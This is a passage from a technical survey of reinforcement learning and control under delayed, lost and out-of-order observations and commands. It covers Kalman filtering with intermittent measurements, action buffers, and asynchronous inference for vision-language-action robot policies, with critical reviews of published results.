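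A late observation can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a sensor reports only the position of a rolling ball, which was 0, 2 and 4 at steps 1, 2 and 3, and then 4 again at step 5. The ball may have bounced off a wall at position 6, or it may have got stuck at position 4. By step 7 it is at position 0 if it bounced and still at 4 if it got stuck. The late observation from step 4 distinguishes the two cases, because it shows the ball at 6 if it bounced and at 4 if it got stuck. An agent that keeps only the newest observation discards this information.

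Karamzade and colleagues call this procedure an exact Bayesian filter, but it isn't exact. The agent samples its guess about step 4 before it uses observation 5. An exact filter would reduce the weight of that guess if observation 5 made it implausible, but this procedure does not. The belief also leaves out which observations are still on their way, which can matter, as the coin toss shows.

After each training episode, the program waits until every observation has arrived, then stores the complete episode in order, along with a record of which observations the agent had at each step. The world model learns from the complete episodes, as it would without delay. The program uses the record to rebuild the agent's incomplete beliefs, and the policy trains on those so that it learns under the conditions it will meet in use.

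The table compares average returns on simulated tasks. In each cell, the first number is for delays drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 steps, and the second is for delays from 0 to 20. The previous section describes DCAC and Wang and colleagues' method. The stacked version of Dreamer receives all newly arrived observations as one undifferentiated input.

| Task | DCAC | Wang and colleagues | Dreamer, stacked | Dreamer, filtering |
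|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3841 / 2144 | 4180 / 4240 | 1960 / 1045 | 4985 / 2959 |
| Hopper | 2395 / 6 | 2390 / 1720 | 2694 / 2982 | 2251 / 1714 |
| Humanoid | 1063 / 112 | 559 / 545 | 522 / 418 | 1854 / 856 |
| Humanoid standup (thousands) | 145 / 140 | 113 / 118 | 93 / 101 | 220 / 196 |
| Reacher | −6.4 / −6.6 | −7.1 / −7.3 | −6.8 / −6.7 | −6.4 / −7.1 |
| Swimmer | 41 / 34 | 122 / 117 | 347 / 348 | 347 / 350 |

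Filtering clearly helps on the two humanoid tasks, which have the largest observations. It also leads on HalfCheetah with delays of up to 10 steps, but with delays of up to 20 steps it falls well behind Wang and colleagues' method on that task and behind stacking on Hopper. The high Swimmer scores are probably due more to Dreamer than to filtering, since stacking does equally well and SAC learned Swimmer poorly in DelayBench even without delay.

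These tasks are also an odd test of the idea, because each observation is a complete state and observations arriving out of order do no harm. A more relevant test uses four robot arm tasks with camera images, where the arm has 50 steps to finish. With delays of about 20 steps, filtering succeeded in 87, 100, 70 and 100 percent of episodes, compared with 10, 100, 0 and 25 percent for a policy that treated the latest image as current. With delays of 0 to 5 steps, that simple policy was better at pressing a button, succeeding 99 percent of the time compared with 84 percent for filtering. The main comparison on these tasks did not include the stacked version, so it does not isolate what filtering adds to a world model.

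Karamzade and colleagues also trained each method on delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested it on three other distributions: 0 to 10 steps, close to 10 steps, and 10 to 20 steps. The filtering agent did much better when delays were shorter and maintained its performance when they were longer. DCAC and the stacked version gained little from shorter delays. Since every test stayed more or less within the training range, the results provide little evidence about delays beyond it.

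Filtering had an advantage only when the random noise in the actions was strong. On HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues' method was level or slightly ahead at low and moderate noise, but at the highest level filtering scored 554 against 338. Most of these experiments used a single particle, because more particles made no significant difference. Since one particle can follow only one branch of a branching future, the experiments give little evidence about how the agent copes with such futures. Karamzade and colleagues note that their filter still accumulates one-step errors, and they assume that every observation eventually arrives.

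### When the agent does not know which action took effect

In these methods, the agent knows which actions the machine has carried out, however late the observations are. With random action delay, the agent loses that knowledge, which a world model depends on. *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations* (Anand, Anand and Vishe, 2026) tested when timing information helps a world model by giving it the time until each sensor's next reading. This did not improve predictions on walking and running tasks, where a new reading only reports the state. The paper then tested a system in which a command takes effect only when a sensor refreshes. Two runs that differed only in the time of the next refresh diverged by 9.14 units of velocity. A model given the refresh time predicted a gap of 7.31, while a model without it predicted 3.02.

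Ji, Li and Shen (2026), in *Modeling Dynamics under Random Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between observation and action delays. Random observation delay affects only the training data, which the program can realign. Random action delay also affects the running agent, which has to roll the model forward without knowing which commands the machine executed. Ji and colleagues therefore follow every possible sequence of executed actions and average the resulting latent states, weighted by probability. With 8 candidate actions per step and 8 steps to predict, there are about 17 million sequences. Averaging every 4 steps and continuing from the average reduces this to about 8,000.

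Each command's weight should be the probability that the machine is executing it. Suppose the machine executes the newest command it has received, and delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps are equally likely. The newest command has arrived with probability 1/3. The one before has arrived with probability 2/3, but the machine executes it only if the newest has not arrived, so its weight is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The oldest gets the remaining 2/9. The published formula uses the probability that a command takes exactly a given number of steps to arrive, when it should use the probability that the command has arrived by then. In this example, it gives weights of 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, which add up to about 0.7 instead of 1.

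Averaging latent states can also lose information about distinct futures, as in the example of the person who stepped aside. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this problem with averaging at every step, and their scores rose when they averaged less often. On a task where a simulated finger turns an object, with action delays of up to 2 steps, the return was 747 with averaging at every step and 860 with averaging every 6 steps. An unadapted Dreamer scored 678. With action delays of up to 8 steps, their best version scored only 316, compared with 287 for Dreamer given the past actions. This gap is smaller than the reported spread of either score.

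### Letting the machine choose the action

ACDA, Wikman and colleagues' algorithm for unknown action delays, has the agent send a table of actions instead of a single action, so that the choice can wait until the delay is known. Row 1 holds the actions to use if the table arrives one step after the observation, row 2 the actions for two steps, and so on. Each row also includes actions for later steps, in case no newer table arrives. A small program on the machine, the interaction layer, picks the row when the table arrives. For example, if a table based on the observation from step 17 arrives at step 20, the layer loads row 3 and executes its first action. If nothing newer has arrived by step 22, it executes the third action in that row.

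To fill in row 3, the agent has to predict the state three steps after the observation, which depends on what the machine executes in the meantime. ACDA assumes that recent tables also took three steps, and looks up the actions they would have supplied. It does the same for every other row, using that row's delay. The guess is right while the delay stays constant and wrong for a while after a sudden change. A recurrent network then rolls the observed state forward through these actions. Its output represents the distribution of the state in which the action will take effect, and the policy uses this output to choose the action.

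Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA with 5 percent noise on the actions. Two of their delay patterns alternate between good and bad periods, as an overloaded network does, and a third imitates a queue with rapidly fluctuating delays. BPQL, the strongest competitor in most tests, needs a constant delay, so it always acted as if the delay were at its maximum. The table shows each algorithm's best average return during training.

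| Task | BPQL, alternating | ACDA, alternating | BPQL, queue | ACDA, queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2692 | 4113 | 3074 | 2898 |
| Humanoid | 585 | 4609 | 5435 | 5806 |
| HalfCheetah | 4320 | 5984 | 4661 | 5898 |
| Hopper | 1329 | 2095 | 3036 | 3123 |
| Walker2d | 1216 | 3864 | 3548 | 4562 |

ACDA came first in 14 of 15 tests, counting the second alternating pattern. Its lead is generally larger when delays alternate, because its guess about recent tables is then usually right and BPQL waits unnecessarily when delays are short. ACDA needs software on the machine to store and select actions. It also assumes that observations reach the agent in order, so it does not solve the problem that the filtering agent addresses.

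Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Execution Gap*, looked for simpler repairs to world-model controllers trained without delay and found that the right repair depends on how the controller uses actions. TD-MPC2 plans by simulating sequences of future actions, and normally sends only the first action of the best sequence. When commands arrive late, the machine carries out a different sequence from the one the planner evaluated. Dreamer uses the previous action to interpret each new observation, so if the machine executed a different action, Dreamer attributes the change to the wrong action.

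For TD-MPC2, Wen and colleagues send the whole planned action sequence to a buffer on the machine, which uses the newest plan received. Across random delay, bursts of delay, lost packets and reordering, this raised the average return from 28 to 73 percent of the undisturbed level. A standard buffer that also updates its plan reached 72 percent, so most of the gain comes from having a stored plan. ACDA reached 44 percent in the same tests but scored 41 percent without disturbance, so its gap from the buffered controllers mostly reflects how well each controller learned the tasks.

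For Dreamer, the machine attaches a receipt to each observation, identifying the action it executed. The receipts raised returns by 13 to 19 percent of the undisturbed level under random delay, loss and reordering, but had almost no effect under constant delay. They helped consistently only when the model had trained on executed actions, and they were less useful when they arrived one or two steps late.

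Adding such a repair to a controller already trained with delay can reduce its performance. On a walking task, TD-MPC2 trained with a fixed two-step delay had an average return of 256 under disturbed conditions, but only 52 when the buffer was added. Wen and colleagues suggest that the controller had already learned to compensate for the delay, and that the buffer compensated for it a second time.

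## Measurements that never arrive

The filtering agent of Karamzade and colleagues corrects its earlier estimate when a late measurement arrives. It cannot make this correction if the network has dropped the measurement. Commands to the machine can also be lost. In either case, the designer has to decide what to use in place of the missing measurement or command at that control step.

### Filling an empty slot

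The simplest response to a missing measurement is to reuse the last one received. This assumes that the state has hardly changed, an assumption that gets worse with each consecutive loss. A deterministic policy without memory chooses the same action for the same reading, so repeating the measurement also repeats the action. A policy that also receives its pending actions gets a new input at every step of the gap, so it can still account for what it has already done. Substituting zero is riskier, because if zero is the target, the policy acts as if the system were on target and stops correcting.

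When a command goes missing, the machine can hold the previous command or apply zero. Holding is better when the machine still needs the same push. An arm that supports a weight, for example, needs a steady torque and would drop if the command went to zero. Zero is better when no further push is needed. Suppose a command of −1 has just moved the object on a line from 1 to the target at 0, and the next command is lost. Applying zero leaves the object on the target, while holding pushes it to −1.

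When a command is lost, the actuator can apply zero or hold the previous command. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, derived the best fixed controller for each strategy and found that neither is better in general, even for systems with a single state variable. Li, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses*, favour holding in most cases, especially while the system is still settling, although the best controller for holding is much harder to compute. A compromise is to multiply the previous command by a factor between 0 and 1 at each loss. With a factor of 0.5, a command of 8 becomes 4, 2 and 1 over three consecutive losses. Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo (2025), in *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation*, point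 out that this also suits actuators that cannot drop to zero at once.

The remaining option is to predict the missing measurement, which requires an accurate model and knowledge of which commands took effect. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) shows how to do this with the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The filter predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction with a measurement. Sinopoli and colleagues treated each missing measurement as one with infinitely large noise, so the filter keeps its prediction uncorrected. No other estimate based on the measurements that arrived has a smaller error variance, but the error can still grow until the next measurement arrives.

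### The critical arrival rate

Suppose the estimation error grows by a factor a at every step, and a random disturbance adds a variance of q. Each measurement is exact and arrives with probability p, independently of the others. Let P be the expected variance of the controller's prediction error just before a measurement is due. If the measurement arrives, it removes the error, and only the next disturbance remains, with variance q. If it does not, the variance becomes a²P + q. On average, the next value is

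P′ = a²(1 − p)P + q.

The expected variance settles at q / (1 − a²(1 − p)) if the arrival rate p exceeds 1 − 1/a², and otherwise grows without limit. With a = 1.2 and q = 1, this threshold is 0.306. The variance settles at 1.17 when 90 percent of measurements arrive and at 3.57 when half do. At an arrival rate of 0.31, just above the threshold, it settles at 156.

Sinopoli and colleagues proved that an unstable linear system has such a threshold under standard conditions, and that for a single state variable the threshold is exactly 1 − 1/a², even if the measurements are noisy. In their simulation the error grew by a factor of a = 1.25 per step, so the threshold was 0.36. The estimate became practically useless at an arrival rate of 0.3, but not at 0.4.

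The threshold describes the average error variance, which rare long gaps dominate. In the example with p = 0.31, the variance is at most 2.44 more than half the time, because the last measurement is usually recent. But about once in 1,700 steps, the last 20 measurements are all missing and the variance exceeds 4,800. At an arrival rate of 0.25, the average is infinite, yet the variance is below 4.6 more than half the time. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) therefore studies the probability that the error variance stays below a chosen limit. This probability is more useful than the average for a robot that falls once its error passes a certain size.

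Systems with several state variables can need more measurements than the formula suggests. Sinopoli and colleagues showed that 1 − 1/a², where a is the fastest growth factor, is always a lower limit on the fraction of measurements that must arrive. It is exact if each measurement reveals the whole state or if only one component of the error grows. Otherwise the threshold can be higher. For example, suppose one error is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and another by −1.2, and a sensor reports only their sum. Measurements from even steps all give the same combination of the two errors, so the controller also needs at least one from an odd step, which raises the threshold from 0.306 to 0.518. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, call such patterns eigenvalue cycles. They proved that sampling a continuous-time system at slightly randomized times breaks the cycles and restores the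 simple formula.

Lost commands have a threshold too, because an unstable system drifts further from its target whenever a command is lost. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) covers the loss of both measurements and commands. In the example with a = 1.2, losing half of the measurements or half of the commands leaves a variance of 3.57 around the target. Losing half of both raises the variance to 8.16, provided that the machine acknowledges each command it receives so that the controller can predict correctly.

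### Why bursts are worse than the average suggests

These calculations assume independent losses, but on a radio link an obstacle or interference often blocks several packets in a row. In the simplest model of such bursts, the probability of losing a packet depends only on whether the previous one arrived, and is higher if it didn't. In the table, the average arrival rate is 90 percent, a = 1.2 and q = 1 throughout, and only the clustering of losses varies.

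| Chance that another loss follows a loss | Average length of a gap, in steps | Average error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent losses) | 1.1 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.51 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 3.25 |
| 69% | 3.2 | 23.5 |
| 75% | 4.0 | grows without limit |

When 90 percent of measurements arrive, independent losses do almost no harm, but gaps averaging four steps make the average error unbounded. Stability in this model depends only on whether the chance of another loss after a loss is below 1/a², here 69 percent, and not on the average arrival rate. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analysed bursty losses in more general systems and found that the error variance follows a power law, so very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

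If a system's error doubles every second, interference that lasts two seconds quadruples it, however fast the control loop runs. A faster loop hides this because the error grows less per step. At 50 actions a second it grows by only 1.4 percent per step, and by the formula for independent losses the system can tolerate losing 97 percent of measurements.

Zacchia Lun and colleagues warn that assuming losses are independent can lead to wrong conclusions about stability. They model the radio link as a chain of several states, each with its own loss rate. The receiver measures the link's state and returns it with each acknowledgement, so the controller has it one step late and can adjust the strength of its corrections. They prove that the best controller does not need to count how many commands in a row have gone missing, which keeps the computation small. They test the method in simulation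 on a pendulum balanced over a wireless link.

### What missing observations do to learning

The thresholds above assume that the controller already has a model. Chen and colleagues (2023) also studied an agent that has to learn one while observations go missing. In their loss model, introduced earlier, each measurement arrives with probability at least p.

To learn what follows from an action, the agent needs the state before it and the state after it. Two consecutive measurements both arrive with probability p². The first algorithm of Chen and colleagues keeps every model that is compatible with these records and runs the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable of them. When p is small, its regret is at most about

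(1/p²) · √(H³S²AK),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. The symbols mean the same as in the regret bounds for delay, and the comparison is again with the best policy that suffers the same losses.

At an arrival rate of 10 percent, the factor is 100. Because regret grows with the square root of K, keeping the average loss per episode fixed would take 10,000 times as many episodes. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because one transition in a hundred is fully recorded, so collecting the same amount of data takes only 100 times as many episodes.

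When losses are rare, Chen and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows more slowly with the number of states. Their second algorithm learns about each augmented state directly. Each further loss in a row multiplies the number of possible action sequences by A, but longer gaps are also less likely. If the loss rate is below 1/A, the probability of a gap falls faster with its length than the number of action sequences grows. The theorem requires a loss rate of at most 1/A^(1+v) for some positive v, and gives a regret of about H⁴√(SAK) once K is large enough.

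This bound grows more slowly than the first with the number of states S, but faster with the episode length H. Ignoring constants, with episodes of 10 steps it is smaller than the first bound only if there are more than 100,000 states. With that many states, 5 actions and a loss rate of 4 percent, it takes about 10³⁰ episodes for the leading term to dominate, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

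Chen and colleagues conjecture that strategies for learning and planning differ above and below a critical arrival rate of 1 − 1/A, which is 80 percent for 5 actions. Learning is still possible below this rate, since the first bound holds at any positive arrival rate. Unlike the threshold of Sinopoli and colleagues, the critical rate depends on the number of actions and not on how quickly errors grow. It has little meaning for motors with continuous commands, because an infinite number of actions would make it 100 percent. Chen and colleagues simulated only delayed observations, so they offer no experimental evidence for the conjecture.

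### When the action decides whether the agent sees

Sometimes the agent can influence whether it gets an observation, for example when a doctor chooses between an invasive test and a safer but less informative one. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, give each action its own probability of revealing the next state. Ordinary random loss is the special case where all these probabilities are equal.

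Between two observations the agent learns nothing new, so it can choose its sequence of actions in advance and follow it until the next state arrives. Ryabchenko and Mou use this to turn the problem into one where each decision is a sequence of actions. They assume a linear MDP, in which a fixed list of d features of the state and action determines the rewards and transition probabilities. Their algorithm's regret is about √(d³K/(1−γ)³), which matches the rate they use as a benchmark for agents that always see the state.

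The bound does not get worse when observations are rare, but it leaves out the data the algorithm needs to estimate accurately how features change under each action. These data come from separate exploration in which the next state is always visible. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows as K²d⁴/(1−γ)⁴. With K = 1,000 episodes, d = 12 features and a discount of γ = 0.99, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theory also assumes that a program can find the best of infinitely many action sequences.

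In their experiments, Ryabchenko and Mou gave the algorithm the exact features and let it choose from 1,012 repeating sequences. Both tasks have six states in a row, two actions and observation probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5. In the first, the agent swims against a current towards a large reward at the far end. The agent learned the best policy at every observation rate, and fastest when observations were rarest, because long commitments made it explore. The best policy is to always swim the same way, which requires no observations. In the second, the reward is in the middle and the current pulls the agent away. The agent earned more when observations were more frequent, because staying in the middle requires corrections that depend on the state.

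### Learned controllers on lossy links

*Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues, 2026) adds a third network, the identifier, to the usual actor and critic. The identifier learns how the system moves while the controller runs, and its prediction replaces any missing measurement. The actor also uses the identifier to learn how a change in its command would affect the critic's estimate. Commands can be lost too, in which case the machine applies zero instead. The critic accounts for this by averaging the values of the command arriving and being lost, weighted by the probability of each.

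In simulated tests, the controller had to make two small nonlinear systems follow a moving target. The table gives the average tracking error after the controller had settled, as a fraction of the range of the motion.

| Measurements arriving | Commands arriving | System with one input | System with two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.021 | 0.067 |
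| 90% | 90% | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.028 | 0.067 |

The errors are small in every row, but the table gives little evidence of how much packet loss matters. On the system with one input, the controller tracked worst when no packets were lost. Each number is the average of only five runs, and the standard deviation without losses was 0.020, so chance probably explains much of the pattern. Aqabakee and colleagues also did not test the same controller without the identifier, so it is unclear how much the predictions help. In a third simulation, the controller brought a power grid back to 50 Hz after a disturbance that otherwise made the frequency unstable.

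The paper also gives a stability proof, but the step that bounds the identifier's error under packet loss assumes that the controlled system is already stable. The theorems include no minimum arrival rate, yet they cannot hold at every rate, because an unstable system that receives no commands cannot stay near its target.

Wafi (2026), in *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems*, compared a learned policy with adaptive control, a classical method that adjusts its gain while the system runs. The policy was trained with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that outputs a single action for each state. Both controllers sent coarsely rounded commands over a link that lost at most 15 percent, at most 30 percent or more than half of them. The system also became more unstable during each run, with the error's growth per step rising from a factor of 1.22 to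 1.41.

DDPG responded faster and oscillated less under its training conditions, but the adaptive controller coped better with packet loss. In a separate test of how much instability each could handle after the switch, DDPG remained stable up to a growth factor of 1.41 and the adaptive controller up to 4.24.

The comparison favours the adaptive controller in several ways. Its gain keeps changing during the run, while DDPG's policy stays fixed after training on the original system. Only the adaptive controller receives acknowledgements, which let it skip the gain update after a lost command. Without them, it would adjust its gain based on movement that no command had influenced. DDPG was also trained without packet loss. The results therefore show that a fixed policy handles unfamiliar conditions poorly, but they do not show how well DDPG would do if it trained with losses and received acknowledgements.

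The adaptive controller's stability guarantee also covers a smaller range of loss rates than the tests do. With Wafi's settings, the guarantee's condition holds after the switch only if the link loses fewer than 25 percent of commands, so any success at 30 percent or more is supported only by simulation.

### Sending several actions at once

The controller can send a plan instead of choosing between holding and zero. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026), each packet contains commands for the present step and the next h − 1 steps. A buffer on the machine stores them, and each new packet overwrites it. When no packet arrives, the machine applies the next stored command, and once the plan runs out it repeats the last one. This is classical control based on a known model, but Wen and colleagues' buffer for TD-MPC2,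 described in the previous section, uses plans from a learned model in the same way.

To choose h, Akbarzadeh and colleagues bound the probability of at least one run of h losses during a task of T steps. With a loss rate of ℓ, it is at most

(T − h + 2) · ℓʰ.

For T = 200 and a loss rate of 3 percent, the bound is 0.18 with two commands per packet and 0.005 with three. The designer accepted a risk of 0.0127, so three commands were enough. At a loss rate of 7 percent, the same rule gives four commands.

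They designed controllers for three systems: a simple test system, a jet engine compressor and an oscillator. Measurements were two steps old, and between 1.5 and 4 percent were lost. The method guarantees that the systems avoid their unsafe states throughout the task with probabilities of at least 93, 90 and 93 percent respectively. These guarantees are lower than the simulated results, in which at least 99 percent of 100,000 runs of each system were safe.

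The formula for h holds only if packet losses are independent. Suppose the link still loses 3 percent of packets, but each loss has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. Keeping the risk below 0.0127 then takes ten commands per packet instead of three. A designer who has measured only the average loss rate would make the buffer far too short.

The stored plans also resemble a fading command. For the jet engine, the main term in the three planned commands is −1, −0.49 and −0.33 times the last measured pressure. The later commands are weaker because the controller cannot predict the disturbances that will occur during the gap. For the same reason, a buffer cannot lower the critical arrival rate in the scalar example. Once a command has brought the noisy object to its target, the best planned command for every later step is zero, so the buffer behaves exactly like zero input. A plan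 helps more when the task itself requires changing commands, as walking does, because the machine can continue the movement through the gap.

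## When the policy's own computation is the delay

A buffer of planned commands keeps a machine moving when the communication network drops a packet, and it also helps when the policy is still computing the next command. The time this computation takes, called inference delay, grows with the size of the policy's neural network, and the largest robot policies need several control steps for one computation. Even with perfect sensors and links, the image the policy started from is out of date by the time the robot acts on the result.

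Ramstedt and Pal (2019) introduced the modern formulation of this problem in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that researchers often use MDPs as if the environment stood still while the agent chooses an action. That assumption holds for a board game but not for a falling pole, which keeps falling while the agent computes. In their framework, the agent has exactly one control step to choose an action, and the environment keeps changing during that step. This amounts to a constant delay of one step, so the augmented state needs only the latest state and one pending action. Their algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, is based on SAC and outperformed it both with and without the delay.

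One step is enough time for the small networks that control simulated walkers to compute an action, but far too short for a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers build a VLA around a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text, and train it on recordings of people operating robots. The vision-language model processes the camera images and the written instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces the action chunk. Most recent VLAs use flow matching, in which the action expert starts with random numbers and shifts them towards a plausible sequence of actions in several rounds, typically ten, called denoising steps. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil et al., 2026) reports that one chunk takes about 100 ms on a consumer graphics card with π0, a widely used VLA, and over 300 ms with some others.

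At 50 actions a second, 100 ms is 5 control steps. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) uses a hardware model to estimate delays for π0, which range from less than one step on a data-centre processor next to the robot to 13 steps on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. These estimates look optimistic. The estimate for an RTX 4090 graphics card is 31 ms, whereas *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 76 ms for π0 on the same card. Complete systems are slower still. On the two-armed robot in *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), computation took 99 ms, the local network about 40 ms, and data processing and logging about 30 ms.

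### Stopping to compute or computing in motion

Suppose a policy takes 100 ms to compute a chunk of 50 actions, and the robot carries out 25 of them, at 50 per second, before switching to a new chunk. In synchronous execution, the robot moves for 500 ms and then stops for 100 ms while the policy computes, so it stands still for a sixth of the time. Its observation of its own position stays accurate while it is stopped, but other objects may move. An object on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm during each pause. The pauses also put the robot in situations missing from its training data if the demonstrators moved without stopping.

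In asynchronous execution, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Suppose the computation starts at step 20, using the images from that step. The robot carries out the old chunk's actions for steps 20 to 24, and the new chunk arrives at step 25 with actions for steps 20 to 69. Its first five actions are obsolete, so the robot starts with the sixth and follows the chunk through step 49. The next computation starts at step 45 and finishes in time for step 50, so the robot never stops. However, the action at step 25 is based on images that are 5 steps old, and the action at step 49 on images that are 29 steps (0.58 seconds) old.

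Agouzoul distinguishes three ways in which this simple scheme, called naive asynchronous execution, fails. First, the motion can jump between chunks. If a cup stands in the way, the old chunk may steer left around it and the new chunk right. Either path is safe, but a robot that switches halfway may hit the cup. Second, the new chunk is based on a stale observation, because the scene has changed by the time the chunk starts. Third, the robot cannot react within a chunk. If somebody bumps the object at step 26, the robot's actions don't account for it until step 50.

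### Making the new chunk continue the old one

The actions that the robot will carry out during the computation are pending actions, which the robotics literature calls committed actions. Real-time chunking (RTC), which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses them to prevent jumps between chunks. It fixes the committed actions at the start of the new chunk and generates the rest to fit, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a photograph. At each denoising step, RTC compares the partly denoised chunk with the committed actions and pushes it towards them. The policy needs no retraining, but each push requires a backward pass through the action expert, which adds to the delay. Agouzoul found that RTC raised the time per chunk for SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 405 to 470 ms on an RTX 3090, or about three more control steps at 50 actions a second.

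A trained version of RTC avoids this overhead. During training, the policy receives the correct first d actions of a chunk without noise, where d varies at random, and learns to generate the rest. When it runs, the committed actions fill those first d positions, so the policy's input is the augmented state. This is close to DIDA, the imitation method described earlier, with human demonstrators as the undelayed expert.

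Wang, Zhang and colleagues point to a related mismatch within each chunk. Ordinary training teaches the policy to produce the whole chunk in response to one observation, but under delay the robot never carries out the chunk's first d actions. Their method, REMAC, adjusts a pretrained policy by leaving a random number of initial actions out of the training error. It also mixes the policy's own predictions into the training data, because the committed actions will come from the policy and not from a human demonstrator. When the policy runs, REMAC starts denoising from the unused actions of the previous chunk, so keeping the chunks continuous takes no extra time.

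### Giving the policy newer information

A chunk that continues the old one smoothly can still head for the place where an object used to be. VLASH reduces this error by giving the policy the position the robot will have when the new chunk starts. If each action is a displacement, VLASH computes this position by adding the committed actions to the current position, as for the object on a line. In training, it pairs an old image with a later robot position and the actions recorded from that later moment, so that the policy learns to use the position for timing. The image is still old, so if the gripper has pushed a cup since it was taken, the policy receives the gripper's new position but the cup's old one.

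FutureRTC predicts the image as well. It leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a small module that works on the compressed features the VLA extracts from each image. The module uses the committed actions to estimate how the arm will move, shifts the corresponding parts of the image, and fills in areas that the arm uncovers. It also corrects the predicted position for the difference between commanded and actual movement. The VLA then receives the estimated image features and position for the step at which its chunk will begin, so the robot can carry out the chunk from its first action. This is the forward prediction described earlier, applied only to the robot's own movement, so the module cannot predict that a person will reach into the scene.

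The method in *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) waits for part of the change to happen instead of predicting it. The policy generates several candidate chunks from the old observation. One control step before the switch, the method takes a new observation and uses it to choose between them. It mixes each candidate with the same random noise, uses the policy with the new observation to predict the direction in which to remove the noise, and picks the candidate that best agrees with that prediction. This cannot help if none of the candidates suits the new situation. With four candidates on an RTX 5090, generation and selection took 60 ms, compared with 35 ms for a single chunk. At 30 actions a second, both round up to 2 control steps, but at 50 actions a second the delay would grow from 2 steps to 4.

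At every control step, A2C2 uses a small correction network to adjust the planned action, leaving the VLA unchanged. The network receives the latest observation, the action planned for that step and the step's position within the chunk. Agouzoul measured 7.3 ms for one correction, which fits within a 20 ms control step even though the VLA needs 405 ms. The network learns its adjustments from recorded data, and since it runs separately from the VLA, designers can combine it with any of the other methods.

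### What the comparisons found

In May 2026 Agouzoul implemented RTC, trained RTC, VLASH and A2C2 in a shared codebase and compared them on two sets of simulated tasks. One set, Kinetix, consists of fast two-dimensional physics tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. On ten of these tasks, with chunks of 16 actions and a delay of 8 steps, A2C2 succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs, compared with fewer than 40 percent for naive asynchronous execution. With chunks of 30 actions and delays of up to 15 steps, RTC was barely better than naive execution at long delays. Trained RTC performed about the same regardless of the range of delays used in training. VLASH trained on delays of up to 15 steps did better at long delays than a version trained on delays of up to 4, but nearly 10 percentage points worse at short ones.

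LIBERO is a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. Agouzoul ran SmolVLA on 40 of them, with 10 attempts per task at each delay. The table gives approximate success rates.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Trained RTC (delays up to 4) | 57% | 33% |
| Trained RTC (delays up to 8) | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH (delays up to 16) | 57–61% | 56% |
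| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

VLASH has an unfair advantage here because it received the robot's true future position from recorded data, as Agouzoul stresses. RTC may also have had an advantage at zero delay. Its listed settings replan after 10 actions, while the general protocol runs all 50 actions of a chunk, so RTC's 75 percent may come from replanning more often.

The protocol may also partly explain why the naive method collapsed. After a delay of 20 steps, only 30 actions of a 50-action chunk are still current, so a robot that carries out all 50 cannot be skipping the obsolete ones and would perform every movement 20 steps late. Jiang and colleagues tested SmolVLA on LIBERO with and without skipping. As the delay grew from 5 steps to 20, success fell from 70 to 56 percent with skipping and from 26 to below 1 percent without it. Their ablation study starts from the much weaker baseline without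 skipping. At a delay of 20 steps, correcting the robot's position raised success only from 0.7 to 5.8 percent, while also predicting the image raised it to 67.5 percent. The old image clearly matters, but the gain from 56 to 69 percent over a robot that skips is a fairer measure of the whole method.

*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most recent large comparison. Their method also predicts the policy's future input, but trains the predictor together with the policy. The table gives success rates on LIBERO at delays of 5, 10 and 15 steps for SmolVLA and the larger π0.5, the successor to π0.

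| Method | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 78 / 69 / 54 | 95 / 74 / 32 |
| RTC | 60 / 58 / 57 | 89 / 73 / 31 |
| Trained RTC | 65 / 61 / 58 | 95 / 74 / 35 |
| VLASH | 76 / 72 / 61 | 53 / 46 / 22 |
| REMAC | 46 / 52 / 57 | 95 / 80 / 47 |
| JEPA-Tuner | 77 / 77 / 72 | 96 / 85 / 58 |

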